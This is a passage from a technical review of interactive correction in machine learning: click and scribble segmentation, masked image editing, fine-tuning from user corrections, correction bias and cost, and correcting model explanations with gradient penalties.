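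Winter and colleagues' system works on a three-dimensional block instead. The user clicks on a structure, and the software cuts out a cube around it, for example 128 points (voxels) on each side, or about two million voxels. It computes the features once, and the user can then add positive or negative marks from any direction, with single clicks or a brush. The software ignores unmarked voxels and doesn't treat them as approved.

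Both methods reduce the number of marks the doctor has to make, but the doctor still has to check the slices that the marks changed. With UniPro, it makes sense to start with the slices furthest from the correction, where drift can build up the most.

### Regenerating part of a picture

A mask has a more or less correct outline, so a program can count the clicks needed to reach it. If someone wants a different hat on a person in a generated picture, though, many hats would do. To make this edit, the user first has to mark which part of the picture may change, usually by painting a mask over it.

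Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove some of it at each step until a picture remains. To regenerate only the hat, the software combines two pictures at every step t:

picture_t = m × new_t + (1 − m) × original_t

Here m is 1 inside the painted region and 0 outside it. The new picture is the model's attempt so far, and the original is the existing picture with the right amount of noise added for that step. Because the real surroundings are present at every step, the model can fit the hat to the head beneath it and the light around it. A finished hat pasted in only at the end would be less likely to match.

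The edge of the mask can be soft. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the original and 100 in the new version, the final step gives 100 where m = 1, 200 where m = 0 and 175 where m = 0.25.

According to the formula, nothing outside the mask should change, but in practice it often does because many generators don't work on pixels. *Improving AI-generated images, pixel by pixel* (Auburn, 2026) explains that most leading generators work in a compressed "latent space", which saves computation but gives up control over individual pixels. In Stable Diffusion, an open generator from 2022, each position in the compressed picture stands for a square of 8 by 8 pixels, so a mask whose edge cuts through a square can't keep only part of it. When the software expands the compressed picture, neighbouring positions also affect one another's pixels, and fine details such as small lettering may change even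 without an edit.

Software can avoid this by copying the original pixels back over everything outside the mask. This keeps a face or logo there exactly as it was, but it may leave a visible seam. It also preserves things that should have changed. If a user removes a man from a photo, his shadow stays on the pavement unless the mask covered it too.

Researchers at the University of Rochester and NVIDIA have instead tried removing the compression. Their model, PixelDiT2, runs diffusion directly on pixels, and Auburn describes its performance as almost equal to that of the best latent-space models. Users can change only the pixels of a pair of glasses, for example, or the colour of a car, without losing details to compression. The user or the software still has to determine which pixels belong to the glasses and whether to include their reflection in a window.

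Software can learn to find flawed regions from marks that people made on earlier images. For RichHF-18K, a dataset that Youwei Liang and colleagues released in 2024, annotators marked the places in about 18,000 generated images that looked implausible or didn't match the prompt. They also marked the words of the prompt that the image had left out or got wrong. The researchers trained a model to predict the marked places as a heat map. They could then turn the hottest areas, such as a malformed hand, into a mask and have a generator fill it in again. The image generators the dataset covered are old now, but the approach is still useful because it can repair new images without anyone marking them.

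### Marks as instructions

The blending formula can't use an arrow, because an arrow doesn't specify which pixels may change and the user doesn't want it in the finished picture. The model has to interpret the arrow, much as it would a sentence.

Photoshop now offers both kinds of control. *New Photoshop innovations bring you more choice and control at every stage* (Subramaniam, 2026) describes Markup, which lets users draw on an image to show the model what they want. They can select areas to recolour, sketch arrows to indicate position or brush in rough shapes for new objects. A separate tool, Instruct Edit with Masks, combines a written request with a mask. The mask doesn't have to be exact, because the model uses the rest of the image to work out which part of the marked area to edit. Adobe promises that unmasked areas will stay as they were, but makes no such promise about Markup. This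 suggests that masking the area to be edited is better when a user has to protect a logo, while an arrow is better for showing where something should go.

*Point & Instruct* (Helbling, Lee and Chau, 2024) shows one way to interpret drawn marks. In its example, a user wants to move one of several dogs in a picture and turn it into a white husky. With words alone, the user would have to identify the dog as the leftmost one and describe its destination as a spot just past the middle dog.

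With their tool, the user draws a box around the dog and a star at the destination. Both shapes appear as symbols in the text field, so the user can write "move [box] to [star] and make it a white husky". The software then replaces the symbols with coordinates. The box might become x = 150 and y = 400 with a width and height of 100, and the star x = 144 and y = 132.

The software also describes the picture as a list of objects, each with a short description and a box. A language model reads the list and the instruction and writes a new list, in which the dog has a new position and description. Helbling and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo for this, with about 15 worked examples in the prompt. An image generator then draws the objects in the new list onto a fixed background, so the scenery doesn't change.

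The language model receives only the list, not the picture. If the list has no entry for the dog's shadow or its lead, the instruction can't move them. A box also doesn't record the dog's pose, and the researchers found that moved objects did not always look exactly the same. They chose the examples for their comparisons themselves. In one, a text-only editor failed to move a red ball, and another system moved the right ball to the wrong place. They had planned a study with 100 participants but had not yet run it.

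Newer models that take images as input can read the marks directly from a copy of the picture with the arrow drawn on it. This preserves more of the drawing, such as the arrow's curve, its colour and what it passes over, but the model has to tell the marks apart from the content. A red circle could mean "change this", "keep this" or "put a red ring here", and a short written instruction usually makes clear which is meant. The model may also redraw the whole picture, so changes can appear far from the arrow unless the software restores the original pixels there.

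Undoing a bad edit should be easy. Photoshop's Prompt to Edit, which changes an image according to a written description, puts each result on its own layer. The original stays intact underneath, so users can compare the two versions and go back if the model has changed something it shouldn't have.

### When words work better than pointing

Pointing is a good way to pick out one dog among several. Words work better for asking for a husky, adding something that isn't in the picture yet, or changing the whole picture.

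In segmentation, text prompts save the most work when there are many objects to select. Selecting 40 apples individually takes at least 40 clicks, but a phrase such as "red apple" can select them all. According to Meta, SAM 3 handles "a hardcover book" but does not support "the second to last book from the right on the top shelf", which a user could select with one click. Meta also says the model performs poorly on specialist terms such as "platelet" in unfamiliar scientific images, although further training on a few examples helps.

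A third option is to draw a box around one example and have the model find the rest. Carion and colleagues compared this with phrases on three datasets, using only pictures that contained the object. The scores are average precision, which rewards a model for finding objects without raising false alarms:

| Dataset | Phrase only | One example box | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 58.8 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
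| LVIS | 54.7 | 76.0 | 78.4 |
| ODinW13 | 63.1 | 82.2 | 81.8 |

This comparison favours the example box, which did far better than the phrase. The box came from the correct answers, so it gave the model the exact location of one object it was supposed to find. If the picture has only one such object, that location is most of what the model has to find. The test also left out pictures without the object, where a phrase still works but there is nothing to draw a box around.

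Another of their tests is closer to actual correction. It began with a phrase, and a simulated user then added boxes one at a time, marking missed objects as positive examples and false detections as negative ones. The score was

cgF1 = 100 × (quality of the masks when the object is present) × (accuracy in judging whether it is present)

where the first factor runs from 0 to 1 and the second from −1 to 1. After three boxes, the score was 21.6 points higher than with the phrase alone. It was also 2.0 points higher than with a simulated user who fixed one object at a time and got an ideal mask for each. The example boxes had an advantage because one box around a missed apple could also bring in other missed apples, and a negative box around a tomato could remove other tomatoes.

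The score stopped rising after four boxes, because more examples can't repair a mask with a ragged edge. It improved again when the simulated user switched to correcting individual masks. A person could work in the same order, starting with a phrase, then drawing example boxes around objects that the model missed or wrongly included, and finally clicking to fix bad outlines.

The phrase and the examples also have to describe the same thing. Carion and colleagues describe the model's behaviour as undefined when the user types "fish" and then draws boxes around tails. A user who wants only the tails should change the phrase instead of drawing more boxes.

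## Turning corrections into lasting changes in the model

A doctor can fix the outline of a heart with a few clicks in Segment Anything, but the model may make the same mistake on the next patient's scan. For the correction to help there too, the software has to keep it in some form. Systems differ in where they put a correction and how long it lasts:

| System | Where the correction goes | How long it lasts |
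|---|---|---|
| BIFSeg | The network's parameters | The current image |
| Live Interactive Training | A small add-on to the network | The current video |
| MultiverSeg | Example images and masks that accompany each new image | As long as the examples stay in the set |
| Cellpose 2.0 | The network's parameters | Every later image that the new model processes |

As BIFSeg and MultiverSeg show, a correction can change a model's parameters without lasting, or last without changing them.

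### Fine-tuning the whole model

Biologists often need to outline hundreds of cells in microscope images that look unlike anything a general model has seen. In *Cellpose 2.0* (Pachitariu and Stringer, 2022), the user runs a pretrained model on one image and draws the cells it missed or outlined wrongly. The software fine-tunes the model on that image, which takes less than a minute on an entry-level graphics card, and applies the new version to the next image. After each further image, it trains again from the original pretrained parameters on all the images so far. Three to five images were generally enough.

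In images of breast tissue, the pretrained model missed nuclei that had no visible cytoplasm around them, probably because the people who labelled its original training images had left them out. The annotator wanted them included and drew 82 objects on the first image, 32 on the second, and fewer still on later ones. With another type of image, the annotator drew 52 of 127 cells on the first image and 18 of 293 on the fifth.

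So little training is enough because the pretrained model already knows a lot about cells. Pachitariu and Stringer showed this with images that other people had labelled, using the score

average precision = correct cells / (correct cells + false cells + missed cells)

On one test image, the pretrained model scored 0.36. Fine-tuning on four small images raised this to 0.68, and 16 images raised it to 0.76. Using all 524 available images also gave 0.76.

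Many of the annotator's corrections were about style. Some datasets outline the whole cell and others only the nucleus, and Pachitariu and Stringer don't consider either a mistake. A model fine-tuned on such corrections has partly learned one person's preferences, so a colleague with different preferences may have to correct it again.

*CSRefiner*, a 2026 tool, uses much the same loop as was used with the 2022 network to fine-tune a newer one, Cellpose 4.0, which includes the image encoder from Segment Anything. The main difference is that *CSRefiner* changes the parameters in far smaller steps (a learning rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.2) to keep training stable.

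RootPainter, a program first built for plant images, trains a network from scratch. As *New interactive machine learning tool for marine image analysis* explains, the user first paints clear examples on six to ten images, until the predictions no longer look random. The user then corrects predictions on more images while training continues in the background, and lets the model process the full collection at the end. A model trained this way helps little with the early images. In RootPainter3D, the version for CT scans, the first predicted heart had a Dice score of only 0.2.

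### Training a small add-on

In one video, SAM 2 keeps losing playing cards as a pile separates, and the user has to make 14 corrections to restore them to the segmentation. SAM 2 stores each correction in its memory of the video, but its parameters stay the same, so the error returns. *Live Interactive Training for Video Segmentation* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of corrections to five by training an add-on while the user works.

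The add-on uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which represents the change to a large matrix of parameters as the product of two small ones:

W = W₀ + BA

If the original matrix W₀ is 256 by 256, it has 65,536 parameters. If B is 256 by 4 and A is 4 by 256, these two small matrices have 2,048 parameters in total, and training changes only those. In SAM 2, the whole add-on has about 35,000 parameters, compared with 3.3 million for the mask decoder it attaches to.

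After a correction, the software updates the add-on's parameters φ:

φ_new = φ − η × ∇L

The loss L measures the difference between the add-on's mask and the corrected one. Its gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each update moves in the opposite direction, with η controlling the step size. Repeating this up to 40 times takes about half a second. SAM 2 itself continues to track the object. When the user sees another error, the add-on generates its own mask for that frame, and the user either accepts it or makes a correction that trains the add-on further.

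With simulated users, the add-on reduced corrections by 18 to 34% on four collections of difficult videos. Those results mostly cover videos that needed at least ten corrections, so the reduction would probably be smaller on ordinary videos. Yang and colleagues also had six volunteers annotate videos with and without the add-on, in random order. With it, the volunteers made 41.92% fewer corrections and spent 23.04% less time on them. They had looked at the correct masks beforehand, which presumably made errors easier to recognize than in real work.

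The software resets the add-on when a new video begins, so someone with 50 videos of playing cards would have to teach it about cards 50 times. The experiments don't show whether an add-on trained on cards would help or hurt on a video of something else.

### Keeping examples as context

MultiverSeg receives the new image together with images that the user has already finished:

new mask = f(new image; image₁, mask₁, …, imageₖ, maskₖ)

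The function f stays fixed, and only the list of examples grows. After ten kidney scans, the model has ten examples of what this user means by "kidney". The user can also undo a bad example by simply deleting it from the list. With a fine-tuned model, someone would have to restore an earlier version and retrain it without that example.

However, errors in the examples can spread to later masks. Sporring describes an experiment by Torpey and others (2026), who ran MultiverSeg on sets of ten images in 100 random orders, using its finished masks as examples for later images. The order affected the Dice scores, and the gap between the best and worst orders was about six percentage points wider with five simulated clicks per image than with twenty. This would be expected if masks made with fewer clicks contain more errors that carry over to later masks. Starting with the images for which the model's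 predictions were most uncertain did not reliably work better than a random order.

A correction can also spread to similar images before training. *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (Shaeri, Woo and colleagues, 2025) deals with models that rely on colour or texture when they should follow an object's boundary. When a person corrects such a mistake, the system makes corresponding edits to images that look alike. In a test, 12 people took 24 seconds per image, compared with 54 seconds for refining masks with clicks and 95 for labelling pixels. Sporring points out that the editing tool, the feedback, the spreading and the training all changed together, so we can't tell from the times how much the spreading contributed. Spreading a correction would also repeat any mistake the person made across the similar images.

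### Why an unmarked pixel is not an approved one

In RootPainter3D, a physician paints red over parts of the heart that the model missed and green over parts it wrongly included. Most of the scan stays unpainted. Smith, Petersen and colleagues (2021), in *RootPainter3D*, train the model only on the painted regions. A simple loss of this kind is

L = −(1/|M|) × Σ ln pᵢ, summed over the pixels i in M

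where M is the set of marked pixels and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the label painted at pixel i. RootPainter3D combines a loss like this with one based on the Dice score, again counting only the marked regions.

Suppose the physician marks two pixels, and the model had given their correct labels probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. Their losses are 1.61 and 0.51, so L is 1.06. The physician has overlooked a nearby tumour pixel, which the model labels "heart" with a probability of 0.9. Because this pixel is unmarked, it adds nothing to L. If the software treated it as approved, it would enter the loss with the label "heart", and training would push the 0.9 towards 1, making the model more confident in its mistake.

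People sometimes leave errors unmarked for ordinary reasons, such as running out of time. In *Automated seminal root angle measurement with corrective annotation*, the researchers stopped correcting root images after three hours and saved the last image even if they had fixed only some of its errors. With the loss described above, the uncorrected part of that image does not harm training.

Counting marks doesn't reveal how many errors people missed, either. If people mark only real errors,

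P(mark) = P(error) × P(mark | error)

If people mark 6% of regions, it could be that 6% were wrong and they marked them all, or that 20% were wrong and they marked 30% of those. Sporring suggests having someone independently check a random sample of the unmarked regions.

A loss that ignores unmarked pixels also leaves out most of what the model got right. An update can spoil those areas without raising L, and the user then has to notice the damage and mark it. Cellpose avoids this by training on the whole corrected image. In the fifth image, the annotator drew 18 of the 293 cells, and the model's outlines of the other 275 also became training examples. This provides many more training examples per drawn cell, but a cell that the user overlooked is treated as background in training.

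The same problem affects progress scores. RootPainter calculates Dice and other scores by comparing predictions with the user's corrections. This saves labelling a separate set of images, but the more errors the user overlooks, the better the model appears to be. In the earlier example, the object has 40 pixels and the mask has 50, of which 35 are right. If the user adds the 5 missing pixels but removes only 10 of the 15 wrong ones, the corrected mask has 45 pixels and shares 40 with the original. The calculated Dice score is then 80/95, or 0.84, while the true score is 70/90, or 0.78.

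### Better masks, better models and less work

Developers want corrections to improve the mask on the screen, improve the model's results on new images and reduce human work. A study can provide evidence of one of these benefits but not the others.

BIFSeg's comparison of two methods with the same scribbles is evidence only about the current mask. In the organoid study with five annotators, CellPose gave better masks during annotation than the microscopy version of Segment Anything, but the model it produced did worse on new images. The tools differed by 0.09 on new images, more than the standard deviation between annotators for either CellPose (0.05) or the Segment Anything version (0.02). During annotation, they differed by only 0.04. Sporring does not consider the reversal statistically established, but good masks during annotation still do not replace a test on new images.

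The Cellpose experiment included such a test. The annotator labelled three new images of each type twice, with the images mirrored the second time to make them harder to remember. The pretrained model, after further training in the loop, agreed with the annotator almost as well as the annotator's two attempts agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the model learned one person's way of outlining one kind of image. Because there was only one annotator, the experiment can't show how well the model would suit anyone else.

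In *RootPainter*, Smith, Han and colleagues (2022) tested whether correcting predictions is a better use of time than labelling images in full. Two of the researchers trained models both ways on three sets of plant images, spending the same time on each method. They then compared measurements from the models, such as root length, with reference measurements. The average R² (the share of the variation that the model's measurements account for) was 0.80 for corrections (standard error 0.04) and 0.75 for full labels (standard error 0.07). The difference was not significant, but six pairs of results are too few to show that the methods are equally good. The two researchers always did the corrections first, so practice may have helped them with the full labelling.

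The physician took 421 seconds per heart by hand, but only 122 seconds per heart for the last ten in RootPainter3D. This drop is striking, especially since the manual method was easier in one respect, as the physician outlined only every third slice and let software fill in the others. However, by the end of the study the physician had practised on more than 900 hearts in RootPainter3D and only about 30 in the manual program.

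In XpertLoop (Jaiswal and others, 2026), experts correct a model's masks, the model is retrained on all the masks corrected so far, and the cycle repeats. The study covered 1,941 CT and MRI scans. Correcting the best model's masks took up to 90.3% less time than manual outlining for kidneys, but 48.2% less for tumours, perhaps because tumours vary more from patient to patient. One radiologist did each timed task, using different scans for the two methods. The estimated saving for tumours was $5.63 per examination, with a 95% interval from a loss of $7.26 to a saving of $26.09. Even a large saving in time may therefore save little money, and the estimate left out the cost of computers and development.

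A system can save annotators time without learning from their corrections. In a study of surgical videos by Dendukuri and others (2026), two annotators took an average of 6.34 minutes per video by hand and 3.56 minutes with a model that was retrained as they worked. With SAM 2, which did not learn from their corrections, they took 1.60 minutes. For finishing a set of masks quickly, a strong general model can be a better choice than a weaker one that improves with correction.

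Some of the remaining corrections may also be unnecessary. Smith and colleagues used the heart outlines to calculate radiation doses, and the uncorrected outlines gave an average dose that was wrong by more than one gray in only four of the last 300 hearts. Many of the time-consuming corrections were small changes at the edge of the heart that would hardly affect the dose. An interface that showed which errors mattered for the dose might save more time than a slightly better model.

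### Clicks, objects and seconds

Pachitariu and Stringer measured effort by the number of objects the annotator drew by hand. Sporring lists the totals for five images of each type:

| Images | Draw every cell | Correct a model trained from scratch | Correct a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue | 663 | 370 | 167 |
| Cultured cells | 897 | 528 | 158 |

Correcting predictions reduced the number of drawings by 293 and 369, even when the model started from scratch. Starting from a pretrained model reduced it by another 203 and 370. The main comparison, of 167 drawings with 663, therefore combines both improvements, and a tool for images with no suitable pretrained model would get only the reduction from correcting predictions.

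The number of objects drawn doesn't include the time spent checking outlines. Suppose it takes ten seconds to draw a cell and one second to check an outline. Drawing all 293 cells in the fifth image takes 2,930 seconds, while drawing 18 and checking all 293 takes 473 seconds. The number of drawings falls by 94%, but the time falls by 84%. If checking takes three seconds per cell, the time falls by only 64%. The whole loop took one to two hours of the annotator's time per image type, but the comparison between methods counts objects drawn, not hours.

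A task with fewer clicks can even take longer than one with more. In the annotation study by Benenson and colleagues, people could place up to four clicks per round, and rounds with three clicks took longer than rounds with four. People who stopped at three may have spent time looking for a fourth error.

The six volunteers in Yang and colleagues' study showed the same difference. Their corrections fell to 58% of the original number and their correction time to 77%, so the average correction took about a third longer (0.77 / 0.58 ≈ 1.33). The add-on may have removed the need for the easiest corrections, or checking its suggestions may have taken time.

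Clicks are more useful for comparing ways of choosing images within one tool. CEREALS, a method from 2018, predicts how many clicks it will take to outline each region of a street scene and favours informative regions that need few. In simulations, it reached 95% of the accuracy of a model trained on all the data with 17.07% of the clicks, compared with 33.76% when regions were chosen by uncertainty alone. This supports considering expected clicks when choosing regions, but a program supplied the labels, so the simulations can't show how many hours a person would save.

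In *Single cell resolution 3D imaging and segmentation within intact live tissues*, fine-tuning Cellpose on 3,468 image slices for 100 passes through the data took 7,757 seconds, a little over two hours. This computing time adds two hours to the human work if the user has to wait for the new model before correcting the next image, but almost nothing if it runs after the user goes home.

### When the set-up pays for itself

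If a tool takes S seconds of human work to set up and then saves a fixed amount per case, the number of cases needed to repay the set-up is

n = S / (manual time − assisted time)

Suppose a hospital spends ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, setting up a tool that saves as much time per heart as RootPainter3D did at the end of the study:

n = 36,000 / (421 − 122) = 36,000 / 299 ≈ 120.4

The time saved by the tool makes up for the set-up time after 121 heart scans. A hospital with 1,000 scans would save about 73 hours overall, while one with 50 would lose nearly six.

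This calculation assumes that RootPainter3D saves 299 seconds on every heart, but that figure comes from the last ten of 933 hearts. RootPainter3D was slower than the manual method at first and became faster only after about 110 hearts. Even then, it had not made up for the time lost on the earlier ones.

Suppose the first heart takes 600 seconds and the time falls steadily to 421 seconds at heart 110, then steadily to 122 seconds at heart 933. The tool loses about 9,800 seconds over the first 110 hearts and doesn't make up that time until around heart 343. Over all 933 hearts, it saves about 31 hours, compared with 77 hours if every heart had saved 299 seconds. With the ten-hour set-up included, the tool breaks even at around heart 612, compared with heart 121 if every heart had saved 299 seconds.

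The 600 seconds and the steady decline are made up, and the real times fluctuated. But any tool that improves with use will look better at the end of a project than over the whole project. XpertLoop's savings have the same weakness because they come from correcting the best model's masks and exclude the work of producing that model. A fairer comparison would add up all the human time from the first case to the last.

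A software repair and the physician's growing experience contributed to the improvement in RootPainter3D, along with the corrections. A feature that restarted training when it stopped making progress did not work for the first 478 hearts and was then repaired. A hospital that starts with the repaired software might break even sooner.

### Forgetting

Training on a new correction can spoil answers that the model used to get right. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of learning from corrections on videos in which objects often split or change shape:

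| What the software trains | Average corrections per video |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.43 |
| The original decoder, after every correction | 32.47 |
| A small add-on, after the first correction only | 21.43 |
| A small add-on, after every correction | 18.24 |
| The whole decoder, used like the add-on | 17.46 |

Updating the original decoder was worse than not learning at all. Training the whole decoder gave the best result when the software used it like the add-on, to suggest masks after an error, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the difference. The result seems to depend on whether the original model still produces the masks for frames it already handles well. The small add-on needed only slightly more corrections than the whole decoder, with about a hundredth of the parameters.

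Another defence is to keep training on old corrections. RootPainter3D saves every annotation and picks each training image with equal probability, old or new. This preserves what the model learned earlier but reduces the influence of the latest correction. With 500 training images and four images per step, the newest one comes up about once in 125 steps. This is a problem for rare cases. Two of the last 600 hearts had Dice scores below 0.7, and both lay next to a large tumour. Even after the physician corrected their segmentations, they were only two examples among hundreds of ordinary hearts.

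Cellpose starts each round of training from the pretrained parameters and uses all the corrected images together, so the latest image doesn't undo what the model learned from earlier ones. Because the fine-tuned model may still get worse at other types of image, Pachitariu and Stringer keep several models. They sorted images into nine styles and trained a model for each, which improved average precision by 0.01 to 0.06 over a single model for all styles.

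A user may have to correct the same kind of error again even if the model hasn't forgotten the first correction. As Sporring notes, the training may not have caught up, the screen may show an old version of the model, or the user may have changed their mind about an ambiguous edge. Testing each new version on a fixed set of older images would separate these possibilities better. RootPainter3D does something similar by setting aside about one in six images and replacing the displayed model only when a new version scores higher on that set, though the score covers only the regions that the physician marked.

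### The bias in what people correct

Users usually mark errors, so the marked pixels are not a random sample of the image. Suppose that among pixels that look alike, a share p belongs to the object. Users mark a fraction a of those that belong to the object and a fraction b of those that belong to the background. Among the marked pixels, the share with the label "object" is

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

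A model that minimizes the loss on marked pixels will learn p′ instead of p. If the current model tends to miss the object, most errors are object pixels and a is larger than b. With p = 0.2, a = 0.04 and b = 0.01, both terms in the denominator are 0.008, so p′ is 0.5. The model then assigns a 50% probability to pixels that belong to the object only 20% of the time, and the next mask may extend beyond the object.

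Further rounds can reduce this bias, because when the mask spreads too far, the user marks more background, which lowers p′ again. If the user stops after the first round, the model stays biased.

In principle, the software could undo the bias by dividing the weight of each object mark by a and the weight of each background mark by b. In the example, this gives weights of 0.008/0.04 = 0.2 and 0.008/0.01 = 0.8, which restores the true share of 0.2. But nobody knows a and b for a real user, because they depend on where the person looked and which errors seemed worth fixing. An algorithm that chooses the pixels can record the probabilities. Even then, Farquhar and others (2021) found that removing this bias does not necessarily improve a deep network.

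The bias is harder to defend in an evaluation. In RootPainter3D, the model's outlines had an average Dice score of 0.991 against the physician's corrected versions, but only 0.945 against outlines drawn by hand in the other program. The corrected versions scored 0.952 against the manual ones. The physician started from the model's outline, fixed clear errors, and probably left edges that could reasonably be drawn differently. Smith and colleagues see this as an advantage because the score counts clear mistakes and ignores arbitrary differences at blurred edges. But the 0.991 also partly measures how readily the physician accepted the model's outline.

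An independent test should use randomly chosen images, including ones that users would not have thought to correct, and it should be large. Smith and colleagues note that studies of this kind typically use fewer than 100 scans. If someone had picked 100 of the last 600 hearts at random, the chance of missing both of the hearts beside tumours would have been

(500/600) × (499/599) ≈ 0.69

More than two times in three, the test would have shown no sign of the model's worst failures.

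## Correcting the model's explanation of its answer

Even a large random test can miss a fault if the same misleading clue appears in every test image. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained a network to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus. They cut small discs from the leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient gel) and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary one. The network reached 99% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, which was suspicious because only about half of the infected discs had visible spots. The researchers found that it recognized infected discs largely by the agar, which reflected light differently in infected and healthy samples.

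Correcting outputs can't fix a model that relies on the agar in an image to predict disease. A user who checks the labels finds almost nothing to correct, and every label they confirm becomes one more example in which the agar predicts the disease. The user can see the problem only when the interface also shows which parts of the image influenced the answer, and can then mark the agar as irrelevant.

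In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) call this approach explanatory interactive learning. In each round, the system shows an image, the model's answer and an explanation. If the answer is wrong, the user corrects it. If the answer is right but the explanation is wrong, the user corrects the explanation, and the model trains on that correction.

### From gradients to a saliency map

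The simplest saliency map shows how much the model's score for its answer would change if each pixel changed slightly:

saliency of pixel i = |∂f / ∂xᵢ|

Here f is the score and xᵢ is the value of the pixel. Suppose the score for "infected" is x₁ + 3x₂, where x₁ comes from a pixel on the leaf and x₂ from a pixel on the agar. The derivatives are 1 and 3, so the agar pixel appears three times as bright on the map. In a real network, software computes the derivatives for all pixels by working backwards through the network once, much as it does in training to work out how to change the parameters.

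Another method, LIME, hides different parts of the image, records how the answer changes and fits a simple model to the results. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) found that LIME and gradients mostly agreed, but LIME took 1.54 seconds to explain the classification of a small image of a digit, while gradients took 0.000045 seconds. The difference matters if the software has to recalculate the explanation at every training step.

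Pixel-by-pixel maps can be speckled and hard to mark. Schramowski and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which takes gradients with respect to the features in the network's last convolutional layer. Each feature summarizes a larger patch of the image, so the map shows regions such as "the agar on the left" instead of scattered dots.

### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross and colleagues turn the user's marks into a mask A, where A_nd is 1 if pixel d of image n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. They then train the network with the loss

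L = Σₙ Σₖ −y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary error, which depends on the probability ŷ_nk that the model gives to class k. The value y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second term measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to each pixel, keeps only the marked pixels and squares the result. The third keeps the parameters θ small, a common way to limit overfitting. The values λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two penalties.

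The loss doesn't reward large gradients in the relevant areas, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Unmarked pixels add nothing to the second term, just as they add nothing to the loss in RootPainter3D.

To see the effect, take an image with one leaf pixel, x₁, and one agar pixel, x₂. Each is +1 if it looks like the infected samples and −1 if it looks like the healthy ones. The model calculates

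p(infected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

With two classes, the derivative inside the penalty comes to (1 − 2p)w₂ for the agar pixel. Suppose the user has marked that pixel as irrelevant, and compare two models on an infected sample where both pixels are +1, with λ₁ = 0.002 and λ₂ = 0.0001:

| | Agar model (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 3) | Leaf model (w₁ = 4, w₂ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| p(infected) | 0.982 | 0.982 |
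| Ordinary error | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Penalty on the marked pixel | 0.017 | 0 |
| Penalty on large parameters | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Total loss | 0.036 | 0.020 |

The models give the same answer with the same confidence, so their ordinary error is the same. Without the penalty on the marked pixel, the agar model would have a slightly lower loss because its parameters are smaller, but the penalty makes training favour the leaf model. When an infected leaf lies on agar that looks healthy (x₁ = +1, x₂ = −1), the leaf model still gives a probability of 0.982, but the agar model gives 0.119 and misses the disease.

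Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out images. This fails if the held-out images contain the same false clue. Ross and colleagues instead suggest raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size, as they are in the table. If λ₁ is far too large, the ordinary error has little effect on training and the model does no better than guessing.

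They tested the loss on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% when trained and tested on digits without squares. Penalizing gradients inside the squares brought accuracy back to about that level.

The researchers had placed the squares themselves, so a program could mark them all. A person would want to mark far fewer images. In an easier test with tiny coloured pictures, the penalty made the network switch from one rule to another after about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the dataset. Fifty marked examples were enough if every training batch included some of them.

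### Correcting the plant model

For the sugar beets, a plant biologist looked at the maps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so the researchers could mask it in every image instead of asking her to draw on each one. They used a version of the loss that penalizes gradients in the last convolutional layer, to match the Grad-CAM maps.

On the original kind of image, the hyperspectral network's accuracy fell from 99% to 95%. A fall is what you would expect when a model stops using a clue that still works in the test images. Schramowski and colleagues had no images without the clue, so they made some by replacing the background of the test images with an average value:

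| Background replaced with | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The correction helped in both cases, but how much it helped depended heavily on which average served as the replacement. The uncorrected network did no better than chance with the whole-image average but still did fairly well with the background average. The six-point gain with the background average may therefore be closer to what a user would see if the agar changed only a little.

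The correction worked less well for a network that used ordinary colour images. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no setting the researchers tried made it ignore the background completely. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which colour images don't contain. Marking what a network should ignore doesn't supply this missing information.

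### Turning the mark into new examples

Teso and Kersting's CAIPI method doesn't need gradients. It makes copies of the image in which the marked part has a different value, gives them the same label and adds them to the training set. In the two-pixel example, CAIPI would copy the infected sample (+1, +1) as (+1, −1) and keep the label "infected". The agar model gives this copy a probability of only 0.119 of being infected, so its ordinary error is 2.13, over a hundred times the error on the original. This large error pushes training strongly towards reducing the weight on the agar.

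Teso and Kersting tried this on pictures of clothes with the same kind of grey squares. Without corrections, accuracy on the test images was 48%. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised it to 82%, and adding three or more raised it to about 85%, the same as with the gradient penalty. As in the experiment with digits, a program supplied the marks without mistakes.

The choice of replacement matters for CAIPI too. One option Teso and Kersting describe is to copy the marked part from another training image of the same class. With the sugar beets, that would replace the agar under one infected leaf with the agar under another, so the false clue would remain. Random values avoid this, but the resulting image may look unlike any real photograph. The gradient penalty needs no replacement, which Ross and colleagues consider one of its advantages.

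### Editing the attention map

In both methods so far, the map is a by-product of the model, so editing it doesn't change the answer until the model is retrained. Some networks instead use a map to calculate the answer. In the Attention Branch Network, one branch produces an attention map, and the network multiplies its image features by that map before classifying them. Suppose a feature over the agar has a value of 10 and the map has a value of 0.9 there. In the simplest version, the later layers receive 9. If the user erases that part of the map, those layers receive 0, and the answer may change immediately.

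That edit corrects a single result, but developers can also correct the model by training it to produce the edited maps by itself. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) describes several methods that use maps as training targets. One, the Guided Attention Inference Network, can learn from pixel-level masks even when only a small part of the training set has them.

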